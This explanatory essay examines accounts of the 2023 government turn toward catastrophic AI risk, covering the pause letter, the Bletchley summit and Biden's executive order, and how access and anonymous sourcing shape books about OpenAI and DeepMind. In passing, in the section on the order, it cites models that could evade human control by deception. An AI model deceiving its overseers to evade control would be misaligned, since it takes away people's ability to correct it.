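# How author position and source access shape histories of AI policy

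## What is being disputed about governments and catastrophic AI risk?

In 2023 the United Kingdom, the United States and several other governments made catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence a stated policy concern. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or similar large-scale harm. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or never recovers. The idea was already decades old. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine repeatedly improves itself, as Oldenburg and Papyshev recall in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). But the idea had little place in public policy until the months from March to November 2023, a period that can be called the 2023 turn.

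Journalists, campaigners, donors, former officials, investors and academics have all written accounts of how governments changed their approach to catastrophic AI risk. They mostly agree on the dates but disagree about what caused the change. Many of them took part in the events or depend on people who did.

### The events

Before 2023, governments wrote about AI mainly as a contest between nations and as an ethical problem. China published a national AI plan in 2017, and an American commission on AI and national security later warned that US technological predominance was "under threat", as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen noted in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). On the ethical side, the White House issued a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

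On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. If the laboratories would not, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. A week later the UK government published a white paper on AI regulation with a "pro-innovation" approach. The white paper mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) as one of several "high impact but low probability" risks for a central unit to monitor.

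Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Six days later the same three executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed, but no leaders from Meta did. British policy had not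 visibly changed yet. On 31 May, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still described the government as "keenly light touch".

Sunak announced in June that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. By October, he wanted the other governments at the summit to describe AI as a possible source of "catastrophic harm", Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023).

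President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. The text, which the Federal Register printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers a great deal besides catastrophe: workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, competition. The part that bears on catastrophic risk concerns "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could

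- help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,
- enable powerful cyberattacks, or
- evade human control by deception.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require companies developing such models to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. Until officials set a better threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Biden also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The order was rescinded on 20 January 2025, the day his successor took office, according to NIST's *Executive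 Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or a failure of human control, as well as concerns about bias, privacy and transparency. In its chair's summary, the UK government added that some countries and companies had agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release, and that Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science.

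### Four explanations

Four explanations of these events are in circulation, and plenty of writers hold more than one.

The evidence explanation is that governments acted because the technology had changed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did things that officials could previously treat as speculation, and progress was too fast to forecast with confidence, so governments needed to plan for a danger that had once seemed too hypothetical. Governments officially gave this reason at the time. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called for an "urgent international conversation" because of the pace of development, and Biden cited the "rapid speed" of progress as a reason for American leadership.

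According to the advocacy explanation, new models could attract ministers' attention, but ministers still needed advice on how to respond. For years researchers, charities and donors, many of them in effective altruism (a movement that directs money and careers by estimated impact), had worked out the arguments, founded institutes and trained people who could advise a government. When ministers began to ask about extreme risks in 2023, these were the people who had answers ready.

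Proponents of the company explanation point to commercial motives. They argue that talk of a distant catastrophe advertises the power of a company's product, draws attention away from harms the product already causes, and builds support for licences and tests that large firms can afford but small ones cannot. This last effect is a form of regulatory capture, in which an interested party, usually a regulated industry, shapes regulation to its own advantage.

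The state-interest explanation treats governments as the main actors, with aims that predate ChatGPT. In this account, the US government wanted to stay ahead of China and keep dangerous capabilities out of hostile hands. The UK government wanted international standing and to distinguish itself from the European Union after Brexit, a motive that AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* also mentions. Even if officials sincerely believed in the risk, these aims could explain when and how they took it up.

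People's views of the risk do not neatly predict which explanation they hold. The company explanation appeared in the Los Angeles Times on the day of the extinction statement, when the paper published *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) with a headline that raised the possibility that the statement was a marketing ploy. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused a co-founder of Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the charge but disagreed, judging the company's leaders sincere. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the European civil-society group AlgorithmWatch makes a milder, related argument that long-term thinking about AI receives outsized resources because it fits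 Silicon Valley's ambitions, though the group also says it takes long-term risks seriously. Sacks belongs to an administration that wants AI developers left alone, while AlgorithmWatch supports the EU's AI Act.

People can likewise use the advocacy explanation to claim credit or to complain. After the March white paper, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed the mention of existential risk and looked forward to advising the government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, remarked in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* that a lot had happened since March, beginning with "heightened concern around societal-scale risks". *Bletchley declaration*, a critical article in The Conversation, attributes much the same influence to a "vociferous group of scientists, entrepreneurs, and policymakers".

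Outside analysts tend to spell out the state-interest explanation more than officials do. Some of the fullest evidence of this thinking dates from after the turn. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how American companies and policymakers came to present AI as a national-security race with China, which by then they were using as an argument against regulation.

### Three questions in one

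Accounts of the turn usually combine claims about what happened, why it happened, and whether it was good, and each kind of claim needs different support. A payroll record can settle whether a donor paid an adviser's salary, but not whether the adviser changed a policy, which depends on what officials would have done otherwise. Someone could be certain of both points and still not know whether the policy was wise.

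The opening of a POLITICO investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, contains all three. Bordelon (2023) first made a claim about what happened, reporting that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He began to offer an explanation when he wrote that the network was pushing policymakers to put "AI apocalypse" at the top of the agenda, and he came close to a verdict when he added that this might crowd out other worries and benefit top AI companies. A reader can accept the claim about salaries and doubt the rest. A reader can also consistently believe that the fellows had a large effect and that the country was better off for having them.

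Verdicts on Bletchley show the same mixture. Daniel Castro, writing for a technology-policy think tank, argued in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US and AI* that the United States had made a mistake by endorsing the declaration. Chace, in *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety deserves two and a half cheers*, praised the British government for "political courage" in keeping long-term risks on the programme. They don't disagree about what the countries signed, but each verdict is partly an explanation, since "courage" implies that ministers were resisting pressure and "bandwagon" implies that they were giving in to it.

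Writers dispute even part of what happened, namely how far governments turned toward catastrophic risk. Quoting only the passages on weapons and human control can make Biden's order look like a document about catastrophe, while quoting the sections on workers and discrimination can make it look like a continuation of earlier policy with a security section added.

### Who writes the accounts

An author's *position* is their employer, funding, career prospects and commitments, so far as these bear on the subject. When the German broadcaster DW covered the pause letter, it reported that Elon Musk was the main funder of the Future of Life Institute, according to the EU's transparency register. That is information about position, and it doesn't settle whether the letter was right. *Access* means the interviews, documents and events that a subject grants to a writer and could withhold. An interview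 with a chief executive counts as access because the executive can refuse it to a reporter who has written something unwelcome, while a published executive order remains available to that reporter.

A *retrospective account* is a memoir, interview or history produced after the outcome was known. A *contemporaneous record* is a document made at the time, such as a strategy paper, a visitor log, a grant entry or an email. Both exist for the pause letter. The text of 22 March records that its signatories asked for an immediate pause. Six months later Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies working towards more powerful models. The two are compatible, since people often ask for things they don't expect to get. But only the interview covers his expectations, and he gave it when everyone knew that the companies had carried on.

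The table lists what each kind of author can usually see first-hand and what each stands to gain. These are tendencies of the position, and individual authors may not fit them.

| Kind of author | What they can see at first hand | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter with company access | Executives in interviews; offices, meetings and documents that the company chooses to open | Exclusive material, a saleable book, an invitation to come back |
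| Reporter without company access | Public filings, grant databases and open events; sources who talk against the company's wishes | Readers for an exposé; a name for independence |
| Advocate | Their own campaign, its drafts and aims, and their own meetings with officials | Credit, donations and progress for the cause |
| Funder | Grants made and refused, the reasons for them, and reports from grantees | Proof that the money worked, or distance from it when influence becomes an embarrassment |
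| Former official | Internal advice, draft policies and quarrels between departments | A defence of their record; a next job or a book |
| Investor | Company finances and founders' private opinions | A higher value for their holdings; rules that suit those companies |
| Academic critic | Published texts, consultations, and conferences they attended | Citations, research money and attention for the problems they study |

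One person can fit several rows of the table. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, published a warning about "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 and by the summer was chairing the British government's AI taskforce. Serving governments also have a position, though they are not in the table. The UK government's later response to the white paper consultation described the government as the first in the world to publish a formal assessment of the risks of advanced AI, and its AI Safety Institute as the first state-backed body of its kind.

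Authors' accounts also tend to go beyond what they know first-hand. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, attended a round table with President Biden in San Francisco in June 2023 and described it on the radio the same week. In the transcript, KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence*, he recalls a discussion of discrimination, face recognition, medical research and disinformation, and says the group did not focus on specific regulatory proposals. He could report all of this first-hand. When the interviewer asked whether the message had been heard, he answered "Absolutely" and said Biden's team was making the issue a major priority. He based this partly on other conversations with officials and partly on his own sense of how the meeting had gone.

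## How does access to AI companies shape the books and news reports?

Much of what outsiders know about the people who run AI companies comes from *access journalism*, reporting that depends on continued cooperation from the people it covers. The exchange usually goes something like this:

1. A writer asks to come in, and the company decides whether this writer is a good bet.
2. The company sets terms, such as whom the writer may talk to and which subjects are off limits.
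3. While the visits and interviews last, the writer has a reason not to annoy the company, for example by contacting its staff behind the press office's back.
4. The article or book comes out, and the company decides whether to talk to that writer again.
5. Other writers notice what happened.

Nobody has to lie or make a threat at any point for this to affect what readers get.

Karen Hao, an American technology reporter, spent three days inside OpenAI in August 2019 to profile it for MIT Technology Review. She gave that date in PBS's *New book 'Empire of AI' investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*. OpenAI presented itself as a transparent nonprofit, but its staff were "really controlling" about what she could see and whom she could meet, she recalled in a conversation published as *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (Cadwalladr, 2026). In her first meeting, Hao asked why anyone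 should spend billions of dollars on this particular problem, and Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, paused for around 12 seconds. An outsider could not have reported that pause, which did the company no good. Access can therefore produce awkward scenes as well as flattering ones, at least the first time a company grants it.

Hao says OpenAI blacklisted her after the profile came out. She later learned of an email in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the article was bad and would affect fundraising, but that they should get on with their work and not raise her profile by picking a public fight. She was paraphrasing the email, and the reason for the ban rests on her word. OpenAI's lack of cooperation is easier to confirm. NPR noted in *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book 'Empire of AI'* (2025) that Altman gave her no interview for the book, and OpenAI did not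 respond to NPR's request for comment.

But the ban can't have been total. Hao told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that OpenAI gave her a comment for a front-page Wall Street Journal story about Kenyan workers who filtered text for its models. OpenAI also spent almost six months discussing whether to take part in her book.

Those six months of negotiation changed how Hao worked, even though she never got the interviews. She described them in a 2025 Mashable interview, reposted by Creative Collaboration as *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI*. (Mashable's parent company had sued OpenAI a month earlier.) Hao told OpenAI at the start that she would bring a critical perspective, and OpenAI said it would still cooperate. While she negotiated with the press team, she hesitated to approach employees. As the talks dragged on, she began to wonder whether OpenAI was using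 the prospect of interviews to limit how many people she contacted. When she ran short of time, she started emailing staff, and OpenAI pulled out. Her theory is that the emails frustrated the company and that it had other books to choose from. That is only a theory, and press offices can be slow for ordinary reasons, but either way the delay left her less time to contact employees.

Before the books came out, Altman also told his followers on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He said these two authors were trying to get things right, while some people were "so intent on twisting things". A company can thus recommend a book as well as give its author interviews. The post partly backfired, since Hao says it made other journalists want to see what was in her book.

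OpenAI knew Hao's earlier work when it turned her down. If companies give access to writers they expect to be sympathetic, books written with access will be more favorable on average, even if every author writes honestly. Readers therefore can't tell from a book's favorable tone alone whether its author held something back.

Writers and publishers also want access for commercial reasons. The publisher of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) advertised the book's "unprecedented access", and The Economist's reviewer repeated the phrase in a line that now helps to sell Mallaby's paperback. Hao told Cadwalladr that access journalism is still hugely common because publications with failing business models rely on scoops. She has built a reputation on doing without it, so she is not the most neutral judge of how common it is, but the incentive is plain enough. (Reporters whose salaries come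 from donors may need fewer scoops and have donors to think about instead.)

### Three books with different access

Hao's *Empire of AI* and Hagey's *The Optimist* were both published on 20 May 2025 and concern Altman's OpenAI. Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had co-written a profile of Altman in spring 2023, and her book grew out of it, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. Sebastian Mallaby writes about Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Mallaby is a former Washington Post columnist and a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. He began his conversations with Hassabis in late 2022, according to Beauhurst's *Book review* (2026).

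The table lists each author's interviews. Hao's totals come from her book, as quoted in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*, and the breakdown by company comes from Hendrix. Hagey's total comes from her publisher. Mallaby gave his figures at a launch event, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*.

| Book | Cooperation from the central figure | Interviews |
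|---|---|---|
| Hao, *Empire of AI* | Altman declined | Over 300, with around 260 people, among them 90 current or former OpenAI people and 40 from other AI and technology companies |
| Hagey, *The Optimist* | Altman took part | More than 200 |
| Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* | Hassabis gave 30 to 35 hours | About 100 other people inside and outside DeepMind, but not Altman |

Hao had more interviews than Hagey, although Altman refused her an interview. She evidently still had inside sources, but readers have to decide how far to trust employees who talk without permission and often anonymously. The interview totals also don't measure the same thing. A writer who spends 35 hours with one man over several years learns things that 35 separate phone calls can't reveal, but may also come to like him.

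Access most obviously affects whose motives an author can explain. Mallaby writes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power", in a sentence quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. He states this as fact, though his main source for it is Hassabis himself. Altman did not talk to Mallaby. The book does include a view of Altman's motive, but it comes from his rival Hassabis, who remarks that Altman "seems like he's doing it for power", as quoted in The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man*.

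Hagey had Altman's help, and reviewers of her book describe a vivid and fairly attractive figure. Publishers Weekly's *The Optimist* calls him "the ultimate comeback kid", and Kirkus Reviews describes him as a promoter and evangelist who concedes that his machines may one day outgrow the need for humans. Hao had no such help. She said in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that it is really hard to tell whether Altman believes the grand claims about artificial general intelligence or has found it politically savvy to use them. Her answer is less satisfying than Mallaby's sentence about Hassabis, but closer to what a biographer can know.

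Access also affects a book's scenes. Mallaby met Hassabis on park benches and in the upstairs rooms of pubs, and The Chip Letter's reviewer noticed how often the book returns to a cosy pub near the family home. In this setting, Hassabis comes across as an ordinary man compared with Altman and Elon Musk. The same reviewer called it a great book but suspected that Mallaby had "become a little too close to his subject" in the pub scenes. Beauhurst's reviewer mentions "conditions attached" to the access, without saying what they were, and notes that Hassabis's family life is almost entirely absent from the book.

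Deepanshu Mohan and Aman Chain, who reviewed Mallaby's book for The Wire, thought that his admiration "sometimes tips into advocacy", that his Altman is less nuanced than his Hassabis, and that he treats Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder whom Hassabis pushed out of DeepMind, as "a case already decided". Suleyman did speak to Mallaby, so an interview alone doesn't guarantee fair treatment. Mohan and Chain also noted that the book leaves out the human reviewers whose labour shapes the models. Hao reports on such workers at length, among them a Kenyan whose team had a quota of 15,000 pieces of content a month. By her own account, OpenAI's refusal pushed her to report more aggressively, but she would probably have gone to Kenya anyway, because she had published a series on "AI colonialism" in 2021 and wanted to write a book about it before ChatGPT existed.

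Mallaby has responded to the charge that he is too close to his subject. At the launch event he said that Hassabis "really does care about safety". As evidence that he had not been taken in, he said that a friend of his, a publisher with no technical training, had cornered Hassabis at a children's birthday party and told him how to build AI. Hassabis replied that it was a very good idea. The story suggests that Hassabis is polite, but it has no bearing on what he does when safety would require him to give something up.

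Mallaby seems to have kept some independence from Hassabis. He wrote a whole chapter about Hassabis's long attempts to get DeepMind out of Google, which Hassabis disliked but apparently could not veto. The Chip Letter's reviewer also credits Mallaby with painstaking detail on how Google lost its lead to OpenAI, and *Book review*, on LessWrong, notes that he documents some of his subject's downsides. Still, the chapter may not embarrass Hassabis much, because it shows a scientist trying to free his laboratory from a corporation.

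The reviews that Hagey's publisher quotes were kinder. In the New York Times, Tim Wu, a law professor and former White House official, called her book critical and "no hagiography." The Economist also called it "no hagiography," and The Chip Letter's reviewer used the same phrase for Mallaby's. Reviewers seem to expect a book written with access to flatter its subject, and to feel they should say so when it doesn't. Wu also praised Hao's book as a corrective to the work of technology journalists who rarely leave Silicon Valley.

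### Where the authors agree

A conclusion deserves more trust when writers with different access reach it from separate sources. Hagey and Mallaby both recount that Musk called his project to settle Mars the most important in the world and was told that a rogue AI could simply follow him there. Mallaby attributes the reply to Hassabis and says it made Musk want to go into AI himself. Kirkus Reviews gives Hagey's version without naming the other man. The two accounts match in substance, but if only two people had the conversation, both may come from one man's memory of it, so their agreement adds little support.

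Hao and Mallaby's agreement about the fear of catastrophe is more useful. According to the company explanation of the 2023 turn, talk of extinction advertises the product. Hao knew this argument when she began her book, and in the interview that Creative Collaboration reposted, she says she had assumed the talk was just rhetoric. Then she met employees whose voices quivered as they told her that the technology could destroy humanity, and she concluded that some of them believed it. Mallaby, whose access was to founders and mostly at a different company, says that every one of the early AI laboratories began with people insisting that they must not destroy humanity. He had planned to bring up the atom bomb tactfully, but found that Altman and Hassabis bring it up unprompted.

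Hao's finding is the most useful result of the comparison because she had no reason to favour the companies. It doesn't quite go against her own interest, since her larger argument compares AI companies to empires, and empires had sincere missionaries. Still, the simplest form of the company explanation, that nobody at the companies believes the fears they express, looks wrong. A milder form remains possible, in which employees are frightened and their fear is also useful to their employer in Washington. Hao leaves open whether Altman is frightened or finds the fear useful.

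Mallaby and Hao also sound more alike on government policy than their access would suggest. Neither expects governments to hold the companies back. In The Wire's summary, Mallaby places the Bletchley summit in a series of failed attempts to govern AI, along with OpenAI's nonprofit board and an independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work. Hassabis ends up hoping to be present when decisions are made. As Hendrix recounts, Hao says Altman set out early to be close to presidents and have answers ready for them, and she thinks his gift for stories suits politicians, who also rely on stories.

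But the Bletchley summit did well at getting other governments to call AI potentially catastrophic, as Sunak had wanted. It fails only by a founder's test of whether it slowed the race. Neither Hassabis's disappointment nor Altman's charm explains why Sunak wanted a summit.

### Who gets quoted in the news

Three authors can't represent the daily press, so researchers study it through content analysis, sampling articles and counting who and what appears in them. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets, combining counts with close reading. The work dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources,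 almost twice as many as academia.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined who was quoted and mentioned in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. People who worked in commercial technology made up 67% of those quoted and 61% of those mentioned, while civil-society organisations accounted for 3.5%. Reporters tended to introduce industry figures as "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and one article cited the warnings of civil-society groups and academics without naming any of them.

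The 33% and 67% figures don't show that industry's share doubled in six years, because the British team counted unique sources across six outlets, while Barakat counted people quoted in one American newspaper. She doesn't say how many articles she sampled, so readers can't estimate how much her percentages might change with a different sample. She also works for a firm that studies the politics of technology from a public-interest standpoint, which may have influenced what she chose to count, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

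Both studies have another problem as evidence about access. A quotation from an industry employee may come from an exclusive interview, a press release, a court filing or a rival who dislikes the company, and only the exclusive interview counts as access. It is also not obvious what share of quotations should come from industry. An article about a new chatbot ought to quote the people who made it, but the same share of industry quotations would be more worrying in an article about a law.

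Other research mostly agrees with these two counts. Nielsen cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, whose review of 30 published studies found that most coverage was positive and framed AI in economic terms, and a Canadian team that found few critical voices in established outlets. But he also cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who complains that journalists play up extinction and so divert attention from present harms. Early work on British headlines about generative AI is somewhat closer to her view, since it found that they alternated between promise and imminent danger.

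These findings can be reconciled. A reporter who covered the May 2023 extinction statement by quoting the chief executives who signed it was both relying on industry sources and writing about human extinction.

### Does company sourcing inflate the companies' role in policy?

There is some evidence that reporters who rely on companies exaggerate the companies' role in government decisions. Brennen and Nielsen found British outlets treating AI mainly as a private commercial matter and "undercutting the role of public action". Digitopoly's *Book review* notes an omission in Mallaby's account of Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet project helped bring about the 2012 breakthroughs in neural networks. Mallaby credits Li but does not mention that the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, gave her half a million dollars in 2009, when no one else would. A writer who spends years among founders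 will hear much more about investors' rejections than about government grants.

However, both examples concern science and business. Neither shows a reporter crediting a company with a decision that a minister made for other reasons. Both studies also fall outside the 2023 turn.

The three books don't fit the inference very well either. OpenAI refused Hao access, and she gives the companies the larger political role. She told Hendrix that Silicon Valley was "hijacking the federal democratic process", though she also thinks the US government uses the companies for its own ambitions. Mallaby, who had extensive access, makes the executives look rather helpless. In a passage quoted by The Chip Letter's reviewer, he writes that after ChatGPT neither Hassabis nor his colleagues had "any more agency than the other contenders in this race". The reviewer found this plausible, "if perhaps also conveniently"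 so. Executives have good reason to tell a biographer that they were swept along by events, and companies are very unlikely to let a writer watch them lobby. Access could therefore lead a writer to understate a company's influence as easily as to overstate it.

The choice of subject may matter more than access. All three authors wrote about companies, so officials tend to enter the story when they meet a founder. The three chief executives who met Sunak shortly before he announced the summit could describe that meeting at first hand, but not what officials had advised him beforehand or argued about afterwards. A reporter who relies on the executives will have a good scene where the account should explain the decision, and readers can easily mistake the scene for the explanation. The meeting may have been decisive, or it may have been a photo opportunity after officials had already decided.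 Finding out would require the government's own papers from before and after the meeting, which more interviews with Hassabis could not replace.

### What a writer without access loses

Hao calls OpenAI's refusal to participate a blessing in hindsight, because it made her work harder at her reporting. Authors in her position are likely to say so, but she also said that the refusal disheartened her and made it more difficult to reflect OpenAI's perspective accurately. She mainly lost the chance to hear the leaders' reasons in their own words and to get their replies to her criticisms.

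Without access, a writer also loses the chance to interview people over time and record what they thought before the outcome changed their memories. Mallaby went to see Hassabis just as ChatGPT was going viral and asked him how he felt. "This is war," Hassabis said, before anyone knew whether Google would catch up. A writer who had to reconstruct his reaction two years later from former colleagues would get a tidier and less reliable account. For anyone studying the 2023 turn, this is the strongest argument for access.

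Writers without access also interview different people. People who talk against a company's wishes are more likely to have a grievance, or to have left, than those its press office puts forward. Hao seems to have been aware of this, since she says that some of her interviewees love Altman and some hate him. But she couldn't make up for it by asking OpenAI to provide people to interview.

The best-known error in *Empire of AI* is unrelated to access to OpenAI. According to an online encyclopedia entry on the book, Hao said on X in November 2025, after Andy Masley and others had checked her figures, that a unit conversion mistake had led her to overstate the water use of a data centre in Chile by a factor of 1,000. In May she had told Hendrix that Google's planned data centre there would use more than a thousand times as much water as the local residents. If that comparison contained the same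 mistake, the data centre would use about as much water as the residents, which is still a lot in a drought.

The unit conversion error is serious, and it weakens the book's environmental argument more than its account of OpenAI. Masley could find it without inside access because anyone can check a unit conversion. There is no similar way to check what Hassabis said in an upstairs room of a pub, so a book that relies on private conversations will tend to receive fewer corrections, whether or not it contains fewer errors.

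## How much weight can unnamed sources bear?

Many of the employees who talked to Hao about OpenAI did so anonymously, which makes them harder to judge than a named source like Hassabis. Readers can't look up an unnamed person's shares, grievances or next job. They have to trust the editors and the reporter, who nearly always knows who the source is.

### What a source can ask for

American journalists usually distinguish four arrangements, which Oxford University Press sets out in material for a journalism textbook:

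- *On the record*: the reporter may publish everything the source says, with name and title.
- *On background*: the reporter may quote the source but not name them, and describes their job instead ("a senior official").
- *On deep background*: the reporter may use the information but can't attribute it to anyone, even vaguely.
- *Off the record*: the reporter may not publish what the source says.

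These distinctions are often unclear in practice. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* warns that even experienced journalists disagree about what "off the record" and "deep background" mean, and advises them to spell out the agreement in plain words. Information given under a promise of secrecy may still be published, since the Associated Press (2024) generally lets its reporters take what they hear to other people and try to get it on the record.

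The agency sets three conditions for printing material from an unnamed source, in a version of its rules that Poynter, an American journalism institute, has published:

1. The material is information, not opinion or speculation, and is vital to the report.
2. The reporter can't get it any other way.
3. The source is reliable and in a position to know.

A news manager must vet the material and approve its use. The New York Times tightened its own rules in March 2016. According to Poynter (2016), a story whose main news depended on an anonymous source would need a long conversation with a top editor, and an editor would have to know the source's identity. In iMediaEthics' *Leaked memo from NY Times reminds staff of anonymous source policy*, a Times editor also asks reporters to explain why the source wants anonymity and to give readers enough information to judge the source's credibility. Washington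 Post guidance, reproduced by Accountable Journalism, tells reporters to disclose any direct interest the source has in the story. A report that attributes its claims only to unnamed "sources", with no further detail, meets neither paper's standard.

### Who asks for anonymity, and who stays silent

Serving officials often can't speak openly about internal arguments. According to Poynter (2016), Washington reporters grant them anonymity "as a matter of routine". But an official who talks on background may be defying a minister or passing on the minister's message, and the two can look identical in print. News Literacy Matters' *What is the purpose of ‘background’ or ‘deep background’ quotes?* (2023) notes that people in power especially have used such arrangements to their advantage.

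Company staff may have signed contracts that forbid them to talk. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat to the equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms.

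The contracts can't have been the only reason people stayed silent, though. Ronan Farrow began investigating Altman for the New Yorker with Andrew Marantz about five months after the Vox report. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, he recalls that people were at first "really, really leery" of going on the record. He notes that no federal law specifically protects AI company employees who disclose safety concerns. But he blames much of the silence on cowardice, because many of the people he approached were powerful and had far less to lose than the national-security whistleblowers he had dealt with before.

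Grantees have a similar problem with donors. A researcher whose institute depends on one large funder can praise that funder's strategy under their own name, but may want anonymity to call it a waste of money.

If praise is safe and criticism is risky, friendly sources will tend to be named and hostile ones anonymous. A reader who discounts unnamed sources will then be biased towards the company, the donor or the minister. Anonymity probably also tilts accounts towards conflict. An official who lost an argument about the Bletchley summit has a reason to call a reporter, while a colleague who thought the summit was an obvious idea has much less.

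### Counting sources

Reporters often say that several people confirmed a claim. How much this should reassure readers depends on whether the sources are independent, meaning they did not get their information from each other or from the same third party.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and each source is three times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI reporting. A 30% chance equals odds of 3 to 7. The reader multiplies those odds by three for each independent source that asserts the claim, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

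| Who asserts the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| One source | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| Three independent sources | 81 to 7 | 92% |
| Three people repeating one briefing | 9 to 7 | 56% |

The second and third people to repeat a briefing add no evidence that it was accurate, because they would have said the same thing if it were wrong.

Sources' motives also matter. If the sources dislike the person they are talking about, they might well make the accusation even if it were false, so each may be only one and a half times as likely to make it when it is true as when it is false. Three such sources, fully independent of each other, raise the probability that the accusation is true from 30% to 59%, barely more than one good source would.

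Readers also rarely learn how many people failed to confirm a claim. If each source would assert a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, the ratio is still three. At those rates, if three people assert the claim and three others, equally well placed and equally willing to talk, do not, the probability that it is true is again 59%, not 92%.

The case against Altman at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to count separate sources. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, sent three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In sworn testimony in October 2025, partly reproduced online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Reuters reported his later testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing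 Altman "for a long time".

One passage in the memo said that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. A reporter who heard the story from Murati, Sutskever and a director who had read the memo would have three senior sources, but the story would still rest on Murati's account of that conversation.

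The memo also covered things Sutskever had witnessed directly. He testified, for example, that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. The same document can therefore contain both strong evidence and hearsay. Sutskever said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

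### The New Yorker on Altman

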